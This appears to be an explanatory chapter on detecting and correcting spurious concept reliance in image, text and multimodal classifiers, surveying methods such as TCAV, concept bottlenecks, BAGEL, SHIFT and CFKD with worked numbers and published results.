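The vectors trained on random backgrounds were better at finding objects on new backgrounds and about as good as before on the original pictures. The improvement was large for cows, dogs and dining tables, so the original pictures of these concepts had probably introduced a bias. Using up to 32 new backgrounds per picture worked no better than using one.

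This remedy requires an outline of each object, and a web is hard to cut out because the leaves show through the gaps. For webs, it would be easier to collect matched pictures of hedges and window frames, each with and without webs. Leaves would then no longer distinguish the pictures with webs from those without.

### Different probe datasets, different explanations

The choice of probe dataset can change the whole explanation. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explained the same scene classifier with two widely used labelled image datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. The most important concepts for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but were plaything and road with Pascal.

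The researchers also used each collection to name 123 neurons, and 60 of them received very different names. One neuron was named "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

Concept vectors also differed between the two collections. For 32 concepts that both contained, the average cosine similarity between a concept's two vectors was only about 0.08, although each vector detected its concept well within its own collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect differences in the pictures are the cause. For example, 12% of the Pascal pictures show a dog, compared with 0.5% in ADE20k.

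They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. This can be a problem for a bias audit. If the spider classifier's training pictures nearly always show webs and spiders together, a similar probe dataset will make the two concepts hard to separate. A sensible compromise is to use several probe datasets, including at least one where the two concepts appear separately, and report whether the results agree.

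Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many concepts were harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. They measured learnability by average precision, adjusted to make common and rare concepts comparable. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. The class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts that explained it ranged from 9.6% for "screen door" to 39.9% for "toilet".

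If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets, it may not be using toilets to recognise bathrooms. The researchers therefore recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class being explained. This rule may be too strict, because several weak cues together can identify a class better than any one of them. For example, it could exclude "eight legs" from an explanation of how a network recognises spiders, because legs can be harder to detect than the spider.

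Long explanations also make concepts harder to recognise. In a study with 125 people, participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts present in a picture when the explanation listed 8 concepts, but only 56.8% when it listed 32. Participants shown 8 concepts predicted the model's answer correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for those who saw only example pictures.

### Concepts that always appear together

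In a concept bottleneck model, each unit learns from labels for whether a concept is present, but usually not where it is. If webs and spiders appear only together in the training pictures, the labels for "web" and "eight legs" are identical. The "web" unit may then respond to the spider's legs, and a test set where webs and spiders also appear only together would not reveal the error.

In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) removed the bill from a photograph of a bird, and their model still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. For two of these three concepts, it did so even without the bird's head.

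They then generated pictures containing several of six solid shapes, two of which were perfectly correlated, and tested the models on pictures without this correlation.

| Shapes that always appeared together | Accuracy for the first | Accuracy for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Torus (ring) and icosphere (a ball made of triangles) | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| Cube and cone | 45.1% | 99.8% |
| Sphere and icosphere | 72.5% | 72.0% |

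In the first two cases, the model learned one shape and used it to predict the other. In the third, it learned neither properly. Imperfect correlations also caused errors. With the torus and icosphere, accuracy for the icosphere began to fall when the correlation reached about 0.9, or lower with less training data.

The problem also affected other concepts. When cubes always appeared with cones, accuracy for cylinders fell to 80.7%, perhaps because the model no longer learned features that cubes and cylinders share. Training a separate model for each concept raised that accuracy by about 18 percentage points.

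Heidemann and colleagues suggest comparing a unit's accuracy on pictures that show both concepts or neither with its accuracy on pictures that show only one. For the spider classifier, the second group would consist of empty webs and spiders without webs. They also tried giving pictures that show only one concept more weight in training. At a correlation of 0.94, this raised accuracy for the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%.

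Results on real photographs were less encouraging. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Heo and colleagues (2024) tested whether concept predictions depend only on the part of the picture that shows the concept, a property they call locality. Covering the relevant part of a bird and covering an irrelevant part changed the prediction by almost the same amount. In photographs of everyday objects, covering the relevant area changed predictions only 5% more than covering an irrelevant one.

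They also tried giving more weight to pictures that show only one of two correlated concepts. In the bird pictures, this reduced the effect of covering irrelevant parts, but lowered accuracy and did not make the relevant parts matter more. Several other remedies also failed, including training the model to resist misleading changes to its input.

Concept predictions can be wrong even when the concepts aren't correlated. In artificial pictures where the concepts were independent, Raman and colleagues could change a concept prediction in at least 40% of cases by altering only irrelevant parts of the picture. Their program searched for the most damaging changes and didn't limit their size, so this figure doesn't describe ordinary use.

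They also prove that a predictor can be accurate without using the concept at all. Suppose the model already predicts some other concepts perfectly, and these provide *s* clues to the missing one. Each clue is available in at least a fraction *β* of the pictures and is wrong at most a fraction *α* of the time. A predictor that uses only these clues can then achieve an error of at most

*α* + (1 − *β*)ˢ

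With five independent clues, each available in half of the pictures and wrong 5% of the time, the error rate is at most 0.05 + 0.5⁵, or about 8%. A "web" unit could therefore be about 92% accurate without responding to webs.

Leakage can occur even in a unit that detects the right concept. If "eight legs" has a value of 0.9 for spiders in webs and 0.8 for spiders elsewhere, the second part of the model can use this small difference to detect webs. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) compares ten designs on six criteria, including protection against leakage and resistance to misleading changes, and finds that none meets all six.

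### One neuron, several concepts

A layer with *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these extra directions to represent more concepts than they have neurons. A single neuron then helps represent several concepts, like the filter that responded to both watermarks and the threads of webs.

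Overlapping directions can cause a false alarm. Suppose the vectors for "web" and "bicycle wheel" have a cosine similarity of 0.1, and a classifier recognises bicycles by their wheels alone. A small step towards "web" is also a tiny step towards "wheel" and slightly raises the "bicycle" score. This happens for every picture, so the TCAV score for "web" is 1, the highest possible. Measuring the average size of the effect would help reveal the error, because the effect is only a tenth as large as it is for wheels.

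An investigator can also compare the vectors for different concepts. In *Probing the Probes*, the average similarity was 0.09 for ordinary vectors and 0.21 for pattern-based ones, so pattern-based vectors may be more prone to this kind of confusion. Low similarity does not prove that a vector is correct, because most random directions in a large layer are nearly at right angles to each other.

Sixty neurons got very different names depending on whether ADE20k or Pascal was used to label them. For most of these neurons, having several meanings doesn't fully explain the difference, because Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a neuron's match with the other dataset's concept was usually too weak to count.

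### Manipulated concept pictures

Someone could also falsify an explanation, for example to hide a bias from an auditor. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* shows that small changes to the concept pictures can do this without changing the classifier. The changes made "corgi" appear important for recognising honeycombs and, in another test, made stripes appear not to matter for recognising zebras. The altered pictures also produced misleading results for two networks they were not designed for.

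The researchers repeated their tests with 70 different sets of random comparison pictures, and the false results persisted. Random noise in the concept pictures also shifted the scores, so poor picture quality could distort an audit by accident.

Bottleneck models are vulnerable in a different way. Sinha and Zhang describe attacks on the input image that change the predicted concepts but not the final label, so the explanation becomes false.

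The best way to protect TCAV is to repeat the test with concept pictures from an independent source. A developer who wants a model to pass an audit should not be the only supplier of the pictures.

### What a credible report should contain

A report that a classifier relies on an unwanted concept should include:

- **The concept pictures:** their source, their number, and the settings in which they and the comparison pictures were taken.
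- **The method:** the layer, the type of vector, and the size of the effect as well as its direction.
- **Controls:** results for random concepts and for likely substitutes, such as leaves or wire fences for a web.
- **A second probe dataset:** results from independently collected pictures, including any disagreement.
- **A check of the vector:** its accuracy on unusual backgrounds, and examples of pictures that activate it strongly and moderately.
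- **A test on pictures:** how the class score changes when the investigator adds or removes the concept, compared with similar edits elsewhere.
- **Unresolved alternatives:** any concepts that appeared together too often for the tests to separate them.

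## Tracing the bias to the data and testing a correction

Once there is good evidence that a classifier relies on webs, the investigator needs to find the source of that reliance to choose a remedy. If most of the spider photographs show a web, better photographs may help. Otherwise, the cause may be an earlier round of training, the network's design or a fault in the measurement.

Data and model usually both contribute, as with the horse pictures, whose source tag misled one classifier but hardly affected another.

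### Comparing the dataset with the network's layers

Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, introduce BAGEL, a tool that compares how often a concept occurs with a class in the data and in each layer of the network. It works in five steps:

1. Decide which pictures show each concept. Some collections come with concept labels. For the others, CLIP compares each picture with the concept's name.
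2. For each class, divide the number of pictures that show the concept by the total number of pictures. This is the dataset probability.
3. For each layer, train a linear classifier to predict from the activations whether a picture shows the concept.
4. Average these predictions over all pictures of the class. This is the model probability for that layer.
5. Compare both probabilities with a threshold, normally 0.5, and draw a coloured link between the class and the concept.

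Here is an invented result for one layer of the spider classifier:

| Concept | Dataset probability | Model probability | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 0.90 | 0.84 | Green: in the data and the layer |
| Eight legs | 0.65 | 0.38 | Blue: in the data only |
| Leaf | 0.30 | 0.61 | Red: in the layer only |
| Window frame | 0.05 | 0.12 | Grey: in neither |

The green link means the web bias likely comes from the photographs. But the tool evaluates each class separately, so daylight would also get a green link if it appeared in most pictures of both animals. The investigator therefore needs to check the beetle photographs too. Only 2% of them show a web, so webs do distinguish the two classes.

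Chorna and colleagues applied the tool to pictures of red foxes and kit foxes. In one layer of a ResNet50 network, most links were green, but "grassland" and "white underside" had blue links, and "brown" and "forest" had red ones. Both kinds of fox have a white underside, so representing it would do little to help the network tell them apart. In a DenseNet121 network that told huskies from wolves, "forest", "mountain" and "wood" had red links, which suggests that the network may associate these backgrounds with one of the animals.

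These links still need a relevance test because, as Chorna and colleagues warn, finding a concept in a layer does not show that the network uses it. The links can also change from one layer to the next, since colours and textures tended to appear in early layers and parts of objects in later ones.

Red links could also result from how the linear classifiers were trained. The researchers used balanced weights, so the pictures with a rare concept counted as much in total as the pictures without it. If a layer contained no information about forests, such a classifier would predict about 0.5 for every picture, even if only 10% of the pictures showed a forest. That prediction is right at the threshold and could produce a red link by itself. An investigator should check how accurate each linear classifier is on new pictures before interpreting the colours.

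A concept can also come from ImageNet, which all the networks in the study were trained on before the researchers trained them on the new pictures. A red link therefore means only that the concept is uncommon in the new pictures.

Retraining gives stronger evidence about the source of the bias. The investigator can retrain the network on photographs in which webs appear as often with beetles as with spiders. If the network stops relying on webs in several training runs, the skew in the original photographs was probably necessary for the bias. If it still relies on them, the investigator can retrain from random weights to rule out the influence of earlier training.

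### Finding the pictures that contain the concept

To correct a collection, an investigator has to know which pictures contain the unwanted concept. Searching tens of thousands of medical images for rulers by hand would take too long. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* proposes ranking the pictures by concept activation, the product *v* · *a*, so that the investigator can look at the highest-scoring ones first. With the web vector (0.6, 0.8), photographs with activations (4, 3), (2, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) would score 4.8, 2.0 and 0.7.

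The method needs a few known examples, which can come from grouping similar explanations. The investigator trains a concept vector on these examples, inspects the top-ranked pictures that have no label for the concept, and corrects the labels. A new vector trained on the corrected labels gives a better ranking. The investigator repeats the process until the labels stop changing.

The study tested retrieval on three collections of medical images. These already contained artefacts, and the researchers added one artificial artefact to a single class in each collection.

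| Collection | Images | Existing artefacts | Added artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019, skin lesions | 25,331 | Band-aids, rulers | Black circle, in 20% of melanoma pictures |
| HyperKvasir, digestive tract | 10,662 | Insertion tubes | Timestamp, in 10% of disease pictures |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 28,878 | Pacemakers | Extra brightness, in 10% of X-rays showing an enlarged heart |

The two measures of success were the AUC and average precision, which depends more on the top of the ranking. Suppose only the pictures in positions 1, 2 and 4 contain a ruler. At these positions, the shares of pictures so far that contain a ruler are 1, 1 and 3/4. The average precision is the mean of these shares, about 0.92.

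The next table compares a concept vector with the best single neuron in the same layer of a ResNet50 network.

| Artefact | Vector: AUC | Vector: average precision | Neuron: AUC | Neuron: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Ruler | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Black circle | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Timestamp | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Pacemaker | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
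| Brightness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The pacemaker neuron shows why the AUC alone can mislead. The neuron ranked most X-rays with a pacemaker above most of the others, but pacemakers are rare, so many X-rays without one still came before them. A person working down that list would have wasted a lot of time.

The choice of layer also mattered. In a VGG16 network, average precision for pacemakers was 0.16 in the fourth convolutional layer and 0.87 in the tenth. Single neurons sometimes did better than vectors. In the last block of the ResNet50 network, the best neuron scored 0.95 for pacemakers, compared with 0.77 for the vector.

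The ranking also exposed mistakes in the existing labels. Example pictures that had no ruler or pacemaker label but scored near the top contained the artefact.

A high score means that a picture probably shows the concept, not that it caused the network to rely on the concept. The study also describes a version that uses relevance to a particular class instead of activation, which comes closer to measuring that influence. Even then, only retraining the network on changed training data can show that the pictures caused this reliance.

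Deleting all the pictures found may be a poor remedy, because in the invented spider collection it would remove 900 of the 1,000 spiders. Adding pictures of spiders without webs and beetles in webs would break the link between spiders and webs while keeping those examples.

### What a correction should change

A correction also tests the diagnosis. If webs caused the errors, reducing their influence should reduce the errors, though different correction methods reduce different errors.

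One quick method changes the activations and leaves the weights alone. It gives every picture the same amount of "web":

*a*′ = *a* − (*v* · *a* − *m*) *v*

Here *m* is the average web score of pictures without webs. If *m* is 2.8, this turns the activations (4, 3) into (2.8, 1.4), as in the earlier example of weakening the web by 2 units. Pictures without webs hardly change.

The earlier classifier computed its "spider" score as 0.2 × legs + 1.5 × web, and retraining its last layer changed the weights to 1.4 for legs and 0.1 for web. Suppose the classifier predicts "spider" when the score is above 0.5. In this simplified example, suppression sets "web" to 0.

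| Picture | Original score | Web suppressed | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in a web | 1.7, correct | 0.2, wrong | 1.5, correct |
| Spider on a wall | 0.2, wrong | 0.2, wrong | 1.4, correct |
| Beetle in a web | 1.5, wrong | 0, correct | 0.1, correct |

Suppressing the web concept stops the classifier from mistaking the beetle in a web for a spider, but it doesn't help with the spider on the wall, because that image has no web. It also makes the classifier miss the spider in the web. To recognise spiders without webs, the classifier has to give more weight to the legs, which normally requires retraining. An investigator who expected suppression alone to raise accuracy on these spiders might wrongly reject the diagnosis that the classifier relies on webs.

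Retraining could improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to the suspected bias, such as longer training or more varied pictures. The investigator should therefore repeat the procedure with a random concept, as Păduraru and colleagues did. If penalising the concept "web" helps much more than penalising a random one, the web probably contributed to the errors.

Suppression can also test concepts whose meaning is unclear. In the hair-colour models of Vitry and colleagues, suppressing the concepts flagged by the gradient probe improved results for the worst group. This suggests that the concepts contributed to the errors, but not that they represented gender.

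### Pruning a skin-cancer classifier

After auditing a skin-cancer classifier, Dreyer and colleagues tried two ways to stop it from relying on rulers, band-aids and red skin. They first pruned (switched off) 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer they had examined, without retraining. Separately, they removed training pictures that contained the artefacts and retrained the network. During retraining, they pasted artificial artefacts onto randomly chosen pictures so that artefacts would no longer predict the diagnosis.

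Both approaches raised accuracy on clean test pictures, especially for melanoma, where the paper reports an increase from 71.4% to 72.8%. Based on this small gain, pruning would have looked like the better choice because it requires much less computation.

The researchers then added rulers, plasters or a reddish tint to clean test pictures. The pruned network remained highly sensitive to these changes. Its accuracy on pictures without melanoma still fell by over 20% when they added the reddish tint. Only retraining strongly reduced the sensitivity. The 472 remaining neurons may have carried enough information about redness to affect the network's answer.

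### Suppressing or penalising a direction

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* compared several corrections for the black circle that the researchers had added to melanoma pictures. Suppression is the calculation with *m* described above. Its selective version changes only pictures that meet a condition, such as appearing to contain the circle. The other two methods retrain the network, one with a penalty on the effect of a small step along the concept vector, and the other with a penalty on sensitivity to the pixels inside an outline of the circle.

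The table shows accuracy on clean test pictures and on the same pictures after the researchers had added the circle to all of them.

| Correction | VGG16, clean | VGG16, circle | ResNet50, clean | ResNet50, circle | Vision transformer, clean | Vision transformer, circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Suppression | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
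| Selective suppression | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Penalty on the vector | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Penalty on the outline | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

No method was best for all three networks. The outline penalty worked well for VGG16 and the vision transformer, while the vector penalty was clearly better for ResNet50. Drawing outlines by hand takes a lot of work, but for VGG16, outlines computed from the concept vector gave almost the same accuracy (0.70 to 0.73) on pictures with the circle.

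The vision transformer also shows why a concept score is a poor measure of success. The vector penalty reduced the average effect of a small step along the concept vector from 1.47 to 0.00, but accuracy on pictures with the circle rose only from 0.27 to 0.31. The circle still determined many answers, presumably through other directions. A TCAV test with the same vector could have made this network look corrected.

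### A comparison of five correction methods

Delzer and Bender tested five methods under difficult conditions. Most of their datasets had only 800 training pictures and a very strong unwanted cue. In the "even" versions, 98% of the pictures in each class had the usual cue, leaving only eight training pictures per class without it. In the "uneven" versions, only one of the two classes was skewed this way.

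One method retrains the last layer on a balanced set of pictures. Another, Group DRO, retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors. The researchers also tested the vector penalty, and suppression with a concept vector followed by some retraining.

The fifth method is counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). A program edits each picture just enough to change the biased network's answer. A teacher, who in practice would be a human expert, then decides whether the correct label has changed too. If removing a web changes the network's answer from "spider" to "beetle", the teacher still labels the picture "spider". CFKD then adds the edited picture to the training set with that label, which supplies a missing example of a spider without a web.

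The table shows selected results. Each figure is the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and cue, so the rare combinations count as much as the common ones.

| Task (unwanted cue) | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | Suppression | Vector penalty | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, even | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling (watermark), even | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
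| Blond hair (gender), even | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colours), even | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colours), uneven | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles (size), original data | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD had the highest average on six of the nine datasets. It had an important advantage because its teacher, which stood in for the human expert, was a network trained on unbiased data. Bender, one of the study's two authors, had also helped develop CFKD. The result suggests that correct answers about edited pictures are very useful, but it doesn't show how well CFKD would work with a teacher who makes mistakes.

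Retraining the last layer had little effect on several datasets, but those networks may still have learned the legitimate feature. To keep the comparison fair, Delzer and Bender reused training pictures, usually only 32. The networks already classified nearly all of these correctly, so retraining had almost nothing to correct. With 372 pictures of follicles, the same method raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. An investigator who uses last-layer retraining as a diagnostic should therefore use pictures the network was not trained on.

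All the methods except CFKD require labels showing which pictures contain the cue. The researchers tried to obtain these labels by grouping similar heatmaps, a technique from Lapuschkin and colleagues. This worked well for the squares, but in the even "smiling" dataset, only 20% of the pictures it assigned to one rare group belonged there. On the follicles, the vector penalty raised accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with the correct labels but lowered it to 68.8% with labels from this technique. A correction can therefore fail because of bad labels rather than a wrong diagnosis.

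Choosing the best settings was also unreliable because, in the even datasets, the validation set contained only two pictures from each rare group. One mistake changed that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the four-group average by 12.5. For the spider classifier, a few dozen more photographs of spiders without webs could help more than a more sophisticated correction method.

### Why removing one concept can fail

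A network often represents the same concept more than once. Suppose a web raises the "spider" score by 1.5, through three neurons that contribute 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Deleting the strongest neuron leaves 0.8, which is above the cut-off of 0.5, so a beetle in a web would still count as a spider. The investigator might conclude that the web wasn't the cause, even though the correction removed less than half of its effect. The web's influence can also move to another class's score, for instance when the absence of a web becomes evidence for "beetle".

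Removing one shortcut may also lead the network to another. If most of the spiders were photographed indoors, a network that could no longer use webs might start to use window frames. Delzer and Bender found such extra cues by accident. In one of their tissue datasets, a black bar covered part of a few pictures, all in the same class. In the hair-colour data, the heatmaps formed groups by background colour instead of gender. The whole audit, including the search for concepts that nobody listed, is therefore worth repeating after a correction.

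Other corrections remove too much. When *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* suppressed the black circle in every picture, VGG16's accuracy on clean pictures fell from 0.85 to 0.42. The study attributes such losses to collateral damage, in which suppression also weakens useful concepts with similar directions. If "web" has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "legs" has the direction (1, 0), their cosine similarity is 0.6. Removing everything along the web direction reduces the leg signal along (1, 0) by 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Selective suppression avoided most of this damage, keeping VGG16's accuracy on clean pictures at 0.84.

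A concept can be removed from a concept bottleneck model by setting its weight to zero, but the other concepts may still carry information about it, and the remaining weights were learned from the biased pictures. Enouen and Galhotra therefore retrain the model after removing concepts. Their method uses the rejected concepts to identify training pictures that are likely to contain the bias, then rebalances or alters the training data. A person needs to judge only the concepts, not every picture.

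Removing a legitimate concept will make the model worse, even if the removal is perfect. Suppressing the web concept in a layer that all classes share might help the model recognize wolf spiders, but it would also make it worse at recognizing garden spiders and spider webs. A penalty can instead apply to the "wolf spider" class alone. The investigator can then check that accuracy has risen for wolf spiders without webs and has not fallen for the other two classes.

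## The same check on language and multimodal models

Text classifiers can also rely on unwanted concepts. A classifier that guesses a person's occupation from a short biography should use concepts such as "patients" or "lectures", but it may rely on "he" and "she" instead.

### Gender in an occupation classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested this on Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies labelled with occupation and gender. They trained a classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted occupation perfectly. Their test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

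The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and got the occupation right for 61.9% of the test biographies. If "professor" is counted as a guess of "man" and "nurse" as a guess of "woman", it got the gender right for 87.4%. These figures imply that it classified about 99% of the male professors and female nurses correctly, but only a quarter of the female professors and male nurses.

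The researchers then corrected the classifier with a method called SHIFT:

1. Break the model's activations down into sparse autoencoder features and estimate how much each one affects the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies. This left 67 features with a sizeable effect.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature most, and at the words whose predicted probability changes most when the feature is off.
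3. Switch off the features that the person considers irrelevant to the occupation. There were 55, including some that promoted words associated with women.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies.

| Classifier | Occupation correct | Answer matches gender | Occupation correct, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
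| 55 features off, retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons off | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% in the third column. SHIFT came close without any labelled biographies of male nurses, because the person reading the features knew what the two jobs involve. Single neurons were almost impossible to interpret, so the researchers used the balanced data to choose the 55 neurons that contributed most to the gender bias. Even with this extra data, switching off neurons worked less well than SHIFT.

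*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this task is too simple to validate the method. Removing gender-related words from the biased biographies before training gave 92.7% accuracy on unbiased data, compared with 89% for a classifier trained on unbiased data. This was a single run with a different language model. Deleting words only works if the investigator already suspects gender, while reading features could reveal a cue that nobody suspected. But Marks and colleagues had built the gender bias into the data, so their experiment doesn't show how easily a person would notice a bias they didn't already know about.

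Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on two larger models in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. On Gemma-2-2B, switching off features raised accuracy only from 69.6% to 72.8%, but retraining then raised it to 94.2%. The legitimate features probably had too little weight before retraining, as when the web was suppressed.

Their own method, CircuitLasso, finds the important features by regression. It predicts the occupation from all the features in one layer and minimises

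prediction error + *λ* × (sum of the absolute coefficients)

The second term pushes most coefficients to zero, and a person reads the features with the largest remaining coefficients. On Gemma-2-9B, the calculation took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, and accuracy after retraining was similar (96.9% and 96.0%). A person still had to read 59 features, compared with 71 for SHIFT, and the times do not include this reading.

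### Sparse features compared with simple probes

Training sparse autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so it matters whether they do better than a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained directly on the activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, including under difficult conditions such as very few training examples, wrong labels and test texts that differed from the training texts. Classifiers based on sparse features did better on some tasks, but adding them to the available methods did not improve the average result. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that sparse features were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in new kinds of user request.

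Both studies measured how well a method detects a concept that someone has already named. Sparse features might still be better at suggesting concepts that nobody has listed. For example, in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to full stops. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about writing style.

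An ordinary linear classifier led to the same discovery. When the researchers ran it on 2.8 million tokens (words or parts of words) of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. Sparse features still have a practical advantage because they can separate several cues that a single linear classifier would combine.

A set of sparse features may also be very incomplete. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test of four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Accurate reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that an unwanted concept will appear among the learned features.

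### Features with misleading names

Some of the autoencoders that Kantamneni and colleagues used had about a million features for a single layer. No one can read that many, so investigators usually rank them by their effect on the output and have a language model describe the top-ranked ones.

These names can be wrong. One feature identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search of the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed it. A name can also be too broad. A feature for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones, because it responded to the English phrase. An investigator looking for a cue in several languages may therefore need several features.

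In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) separate a concept's name from the evidence that a classifier uses the concept. They add small modules to several layers of a language model and train the classifier to predict from the modules' outputs, which serve as concepts without predefined names. After training, two language models each propose a name for each concept, and a third chooses between the two names.

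To test which concepts a classifier relies on, the researchers switch off the concepts that most support an answer, then switch off the same number of concepts chosen at random. If the first change lowers the answer's probability much more, the classifier relies on those concepts, whatever they are called. But the classifier's design can reduce accuracy. On a task with 28 emotion labels, the average F1 score fell from 0.523 to 0.459. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A version that started from an already trained emotion classifier scored 0.509.

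### Words tied too strongly to toxicity

Websites use toxicity classifiers to find abusive comments, but these classifiers may react to a swear word even in a friendly comment. In *Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied this with five concepts: "obscene", "threat", "insult", "identity attack" and "sexually explicit". Their classifier was a version of the language model RoBERTa, trained on comments from news sites and other platforms.

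They trained a second network to recognise the concepts, then compared the two networks' gradients. If *f* is the toxicity score and *g* is the score for one concept, the concept gradient is

(∇*g* · ∇*f*) / ‖∇*g*‖²

The concept gradient is, to a first approximation, how much the toxicity score rises when the smallest change to the text's internal representation that raises the concept score by 1 is made. Suppose ∇*g* for "insult" is (2, 1) and ∇*f* is (1, 0.5). Dividing their dot product, 2.5, by the squared length of ∇*g*, 5, gives a concept gradient of 0.5. Unlike a CAV, which has the same direction for every text, ∇*g* can vary between texts.

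The toxicity classifier made 232 mistakes on 10,000 test comments. The researchers asked a language model which words had caused each mistake, and grouped similar words into sets. For each set, they averaged the absolute concept gradients over all comments that contained any of its words. The first set was linked especially strongly to "insult".

This is weak evidence of bias. The language model's output is only a guess at which words caused the classifier's errors, and many comments with rude words really are insults. A more direct test would be to delete or replace the words and measure how the toxicity score changes.

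Garg and colleagues also tried to correct the problem. They trained a classifier on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments, then retrained it with 1,000 extra toxic sentences that contained none of the words in the first set. On 200 comments from another source, the retrained classifier mislabeled 15 harmless comments as toxic, up from 9 before retraining. It missed 9 toxic comments both times, and its F1 score fell from 91.0% to 88.0%.

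The researchers added toxic sentences without the listed words but no harmless sentences with them, because they considered the words inherently toxic. Yet their test set included harmless comments with swear words, such as "Damn it feels great to see a good Bulls team". The new sentences also raised the share of toxic training examples from 50% to 60%, which may have made the classifier more likely to call a comment toxic.

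### Cues that mislead models that answer in words

Multimodal language models take both pictures and text as input and answer in words. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, tested whether the surroundings of an object affect such a model's answers. Like OCCAM, their method needs no access to the model's internals:

1. Ask GPT-4 for 32 things that often appear in pictures of the object, such as a road for a fire hydrant. Remove parts of the object and anything that is hard to detect, such as sunlight.
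2. Use an object detector to rank pictures of the object by how clearly they show each cue.
3. Take the 50 or 100 pictures at each end of the ranking and ask the model, in three different wordings, whether it sees the object.
4. Subtract the share of "yes" answers for the pictures without the cue from the share for those with it. Report the cue with the largest gap.

The researchers repeated the procedure on pictures without the object to see whether the cue alone made the model report the object. The table shows averages for COCO, a collection of pictures of everyday scenes.

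| Model | Object recognised, with cue | Object recognised, without cue | Object falsely reported, with cue | Object falsely reported, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

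Newer models have superseded these five. Four date from 2024 and Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026, so the figures may not apply to current models. The figures also don't show steady progress, since Qwen3.5-9B had smaller gaps than Qwen2-VL-7B on COCO but larger ones on a set of 100 ImageNet classes. Hosseini and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results.

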